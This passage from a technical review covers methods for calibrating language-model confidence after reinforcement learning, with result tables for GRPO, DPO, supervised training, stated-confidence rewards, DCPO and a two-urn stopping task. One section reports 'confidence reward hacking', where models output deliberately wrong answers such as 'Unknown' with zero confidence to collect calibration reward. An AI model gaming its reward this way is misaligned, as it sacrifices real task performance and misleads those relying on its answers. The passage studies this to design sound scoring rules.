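| XSTest | 4B | 87.78 / 87.56 | 12.21 / 8.89 | 6.22 |
| XSTest | 8B | 86.22 / 88.67 | 13.54 / 6.41 | 5.67 |

Every measured ECE is above the prediction and below the full error rate, so the loss removed some of the saturation but less than it could have. The loss had a weight of only 0.001, which may have been too small for the token to reach the best q. The models also trained on the same 500 examples 20 times. If they were right more often on those examples than on new ones, their confidence would match the higher accuracy.

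With more possible answers, the predicted overconfidence is smaller, because an even target gives the wrong answer a smaller share. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, the predicted overconfidence for the 1.7B model is about 5 points. The measured ECE was 15.97, which is lower than GRPO's 24.39 but too high for the even target to explain most of it.

The method had little overall effect on accuracy. Across 12 combinations of model and test, it averaged 86.3%, compared with 86.0% for GRPO, though the 4B model lost 2.7 points on CommonsenseQA. Its average ECE was 8.5, compared with 13.3 for GRPO and 6.3 for supervised training. Yaldiz and colleagues chose the saved version of each model that did best on the test set, so the results may somewhat overstate performance.

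Recalibrating a trained model takes less compute than retraining it with the corrective loss. Isotonic regression, fitted to ordinary GRPO models on part of the moderation data, reduced the ECE on the rest to between 4.1 and 4.9, lower than with the corrective loss alone. On XSTest, recalibrated GRPO did better for two of the three model sizes. Combining the corrective loss with isotonic regression gave the lowest ECE in most cases. The paper doesn't report whether the corrective loss also improved discrimination, which would be a stronger reason to retrain a model because recalibration can't improve it.

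This method calibrates the commit logits directly, but the models had all the information from the start and could not gather more evidence before answering. An agent like the one in the two-urn task writes no reasoning that its answer could contradict, so it could always use the true urn as its target, which would give q = p.

### Supervised training after reinforcement learning

Another option is to calibrate the model with supervised training after reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains why this should work. Supervised training minimises the negative log probability of the correct output. On average, this loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, so it is lowest when the two distributions match. Reinforcement learning has no such target and keeps moving probability towards any answer with even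 a slight advantage.

The argument depends on which outputs the model learns from. For open-ended questions, Xie and colleagues sampled the model's own solutions and kept the correct ones, a technique called self-distillation. A model that sees only correct solutions does not learn how often it is wrong, so they also showed it correct and incorrect solutions, each followed by the question of whether the answer was correct, with "Yes" or "No" as the target. They used self-distillation to preserve accuracy. Training on the original solutions to a set of school mathematics problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

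They trained Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, in three ways on the same questions. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The last column covers the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average ECE | Average AUROC | Least confident BoolQ answers: confidence / accuracy |
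|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.939 / 55.1% |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.607 / 58.1% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.971 / 59.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.969 / 58.1% |

The supervised model is nearly calibrated even where its confidence is lowest, while the GRPO model assigns probabilities near 1 to answers that are right 60% of the time. Supervised training also improved discrimination. Its main drawback is that it requires a labelled dataset (35,000 examples here) and another stage of training. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell by 1.7 points.

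For the four tasks with a fixed set of answers, including BoolQ, confidence is the probability of the chosen answer, renormalised over that set, so the method calibrates the commit probability. For mathematics and factual questions, it calibrates the separate "Yes" or "No" readout.

Xie and colleagues also tested a program that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in its TriviaQA answer was below a threshold. Looking up documents for every question raised the supervised model's accuracy by 19.75 points. A threshold of 0.7 raised it by 18.75 points with lookups for only 58% of questions. The original model's confidence was usually below 0.1 or above 0.9, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions with lookups from 25% to 31%.

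A rule outside the policy determined this decision and allowed only one extra lookup. When the program looked up documents, it returned whichever of the two answers had the higher confidence. That selection could make the returned answers overconfident even if the confidence in each answer was calibrated beforehand, but the paper reports only their accuracy.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also learn to state its confidence as a number after it answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward the model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between its stated confidence and that result. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states p, the average reward is

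p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating its true probability.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained for both correctness and calibration on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.03 and its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% after training for correctness alone. On six other datasets, the model was still considerably miscalibrated, but its average ECE of 0.21 was much lower than the 0.46 after training for correctness alone and the original model's 0.40.

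The new reward trains a separate stated confidence, but only the right-or-wrong term trains the probability of the answer itself, and that term tends to push it towards 1. Damani and colleagues report the answer probability only for the model trained for correctness alone. Its ECE was 0.36, almost equal to the error rate of 0.37, but its AUROC was 0.72, the highest of any method on those questions and slightly above the 0.69 for the new stated confidence. The answer probability therefore ranked answers well but was poorly calibrated, which recalibration might have fixed. On the other datasets, the stated confidence ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60.

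The choice of scoring rule matters more for stated confidence than for q, because the model controls what it is forecasting. It can give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and get a perfect calibration score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If the reward is correctness plus the log score, an honest attempt has a negative average reward when its probability of being right, p, is below 65%. A deliberately wrong answer then gets a higher reward, because its reward is zero. With twice the Brier score, the threshold is 50%. With the Brier score counted once, as in Damani and colleagues' reward, the average reward for an honest attempt is p², which is never negative.

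Tan and colleagues found this behaviour in practice. When they trained a small model on a confidence score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets. On questions with missing paragraphs, training for correctness alone gave 62.7% accuracy on easy questions and 21.0% on hard ones. Adding the log score reduced these accuracies to 20.2% and 2.0%, and some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Adding the Brier score once gave 63.2% and 20.3%.

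The agent can't use this trick on a commit probability, because q forecasts which urn is in use, not whether the agent will succeed. The agent can't make either urn certain to be wrong, so a designer can train q with the log score alone.

### Separate signals for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward makes them conflict. In an overconfident model, the calibration term favours less confident responses. If confident responses are more often right, shifting probability away from them lowers accuracy.

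Their proof holds the accuracy target fixed, although accuracy changes along with the responses. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with a confidence of 0.90, and the rest are wrong, with a confidence of 0.80. Average confidence then exceeds accuracy by 0.35. Moving a tenth of the total probability from wrong responses to right ones raises average confidence by 0.01 and accuracy by 0.10, so the gap shrinks to 0.26 and calibration improves along with accuracy. The two goals can conflict when the training signal treats the target as fixed, but they don't have to.

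Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) trains the reasoning tokens only on correctness and the stated confidence only on calibration. The confidence target is the average of the response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if not) and the share of correct answers among eight responses to the same question. Using the group's share makes the signal less noisy and requires no extra sampling, because GRPO already generates the group.

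With Qwen3-8B on five mathematics tests, DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Damani and colleagues' combined reward gave 56.5% and 0.139. Ordinary GRPO had an accuracy of 60.4%, but only 57.4% when the prompt also asked for a confidence, so part of GRPO's advantage over the combined reward may come from the prompt. The clearest evidence for separating the signals is that DCPO without the separation had an accuracy of 57.3% and an ECE of 0.258.

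The reward for confidence is based on the absolute distance from the target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule. Absolute distance is lowest on average at the median target. Suppose 70% of a large group of responses are right and the model can't tell which. The target is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one, so the best confidence is 0.85. With squared distance it would be 0.70, the actual share of right responses. Using squared distance might therefore improve DCPO's calibration further.

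DCPO also trains the commit logits with only the right-or-wrong reward. Its tests used mathematics and programming problems, where the model can reason for longer but can't gather new evidence.

### Predicting success over many steps

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) studies a setting closer to sequential decision-making. A language model carries out simulated household tasks in text and states with every action how likely it is to complete the task, which is close to a value estimate in words. Training scores each forecast against the final result, mainly with the Brier score.

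In four versions of the training, the ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, while the share of tasks completed stayed near 20%. Much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. The untrained agent's average confidence was 0.475, but 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always reported a confidence of 0.057 would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, so some did no better than this constant forecast.

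Part of the remaining error may come from a bonus meant to keep confidence away from 0 and 1. One version added 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) to the reward, where c is the stated confidence. The c that maximizes expected reward is then (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of the true success probability p, which is too high by 0.127 at a 5.7% success rate. The measured ECE for that version was 0.115.

The agents learned something beyond the base rate. For the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Hathidara traced this gain mostly to recognising hard tasks. Among attempts at the same task, the trained agents were not detectably better at telling which would succeed. In a second set of text games, they did get better at distinguishing such attempts early in the episode.

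In *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model predicts whether its action will succeed. Training gives extra weight to attempts with wrong predictions but doesn't score the predictions directly. When those attempts counted double, the share of predicted successes that failed on science questions fell from 73% early in training to 24% late, compared with 75% to 34% under the base method. Giving extra weight to failures alone reduced it to 25%, so the predictions may have added little. They seem to have helped more on tool-use tasks, with 34% compared with 39%. The predictions are only "success", "failure" or "uncertain", so an evaluator has no numerical probability to check.

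### Protecting the stopping rule

None of these experiments trained commit logits with a scoring rule while the agent chose when to stop paying for evidence. That combination raises a new problem, because a scoring rule also changes how much an answer is worth. The table shows the two-urn agent's average earnings after the cost of its draws, assuming it names the leading urn and has q = p:

| Lead at which the agent stops | Task reward only | With log score added | With Brier score subtracted |
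|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.086 | 0.386 |
| 3 | 0.534 | 0.273 | 0.466 |
| 4 | 0.467 | 0.324 | 0.436 |
| 5 | 0.364 | 0.290 | 0.350 |

With the log score added, the best agent waits for a lead of 4. It is calibrated and makes fewer mistakes, but it draws 9.3 balls on average instead of 6.4, and its earnings from the original task fall by 12%. Subtracting the Brier score instead leaves the best lead at 3 unless the Brier score's weight is above about 1.8.

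A designer can avoid this by using separate training signals, as DCPO does for reasoning and confidence. The scoring rule depends only on the difference between the commit logits, so it can train that difference without affecting the choice between drawing and committing. The task reward then trains only that choice.

The agent should also name the more likely urn during this training instead of sampling from q. If it samples with q = p, an answer at a lead of 3 is worth only 0.729 on average, not 0.854. After subtracting the penalty for draws, the task reward would then be 0.409 for stopping at a lead of 3, which is the right rule, and 0.406 for stopping at a lead of 4, so the agent would have little incentive not to wait too long.
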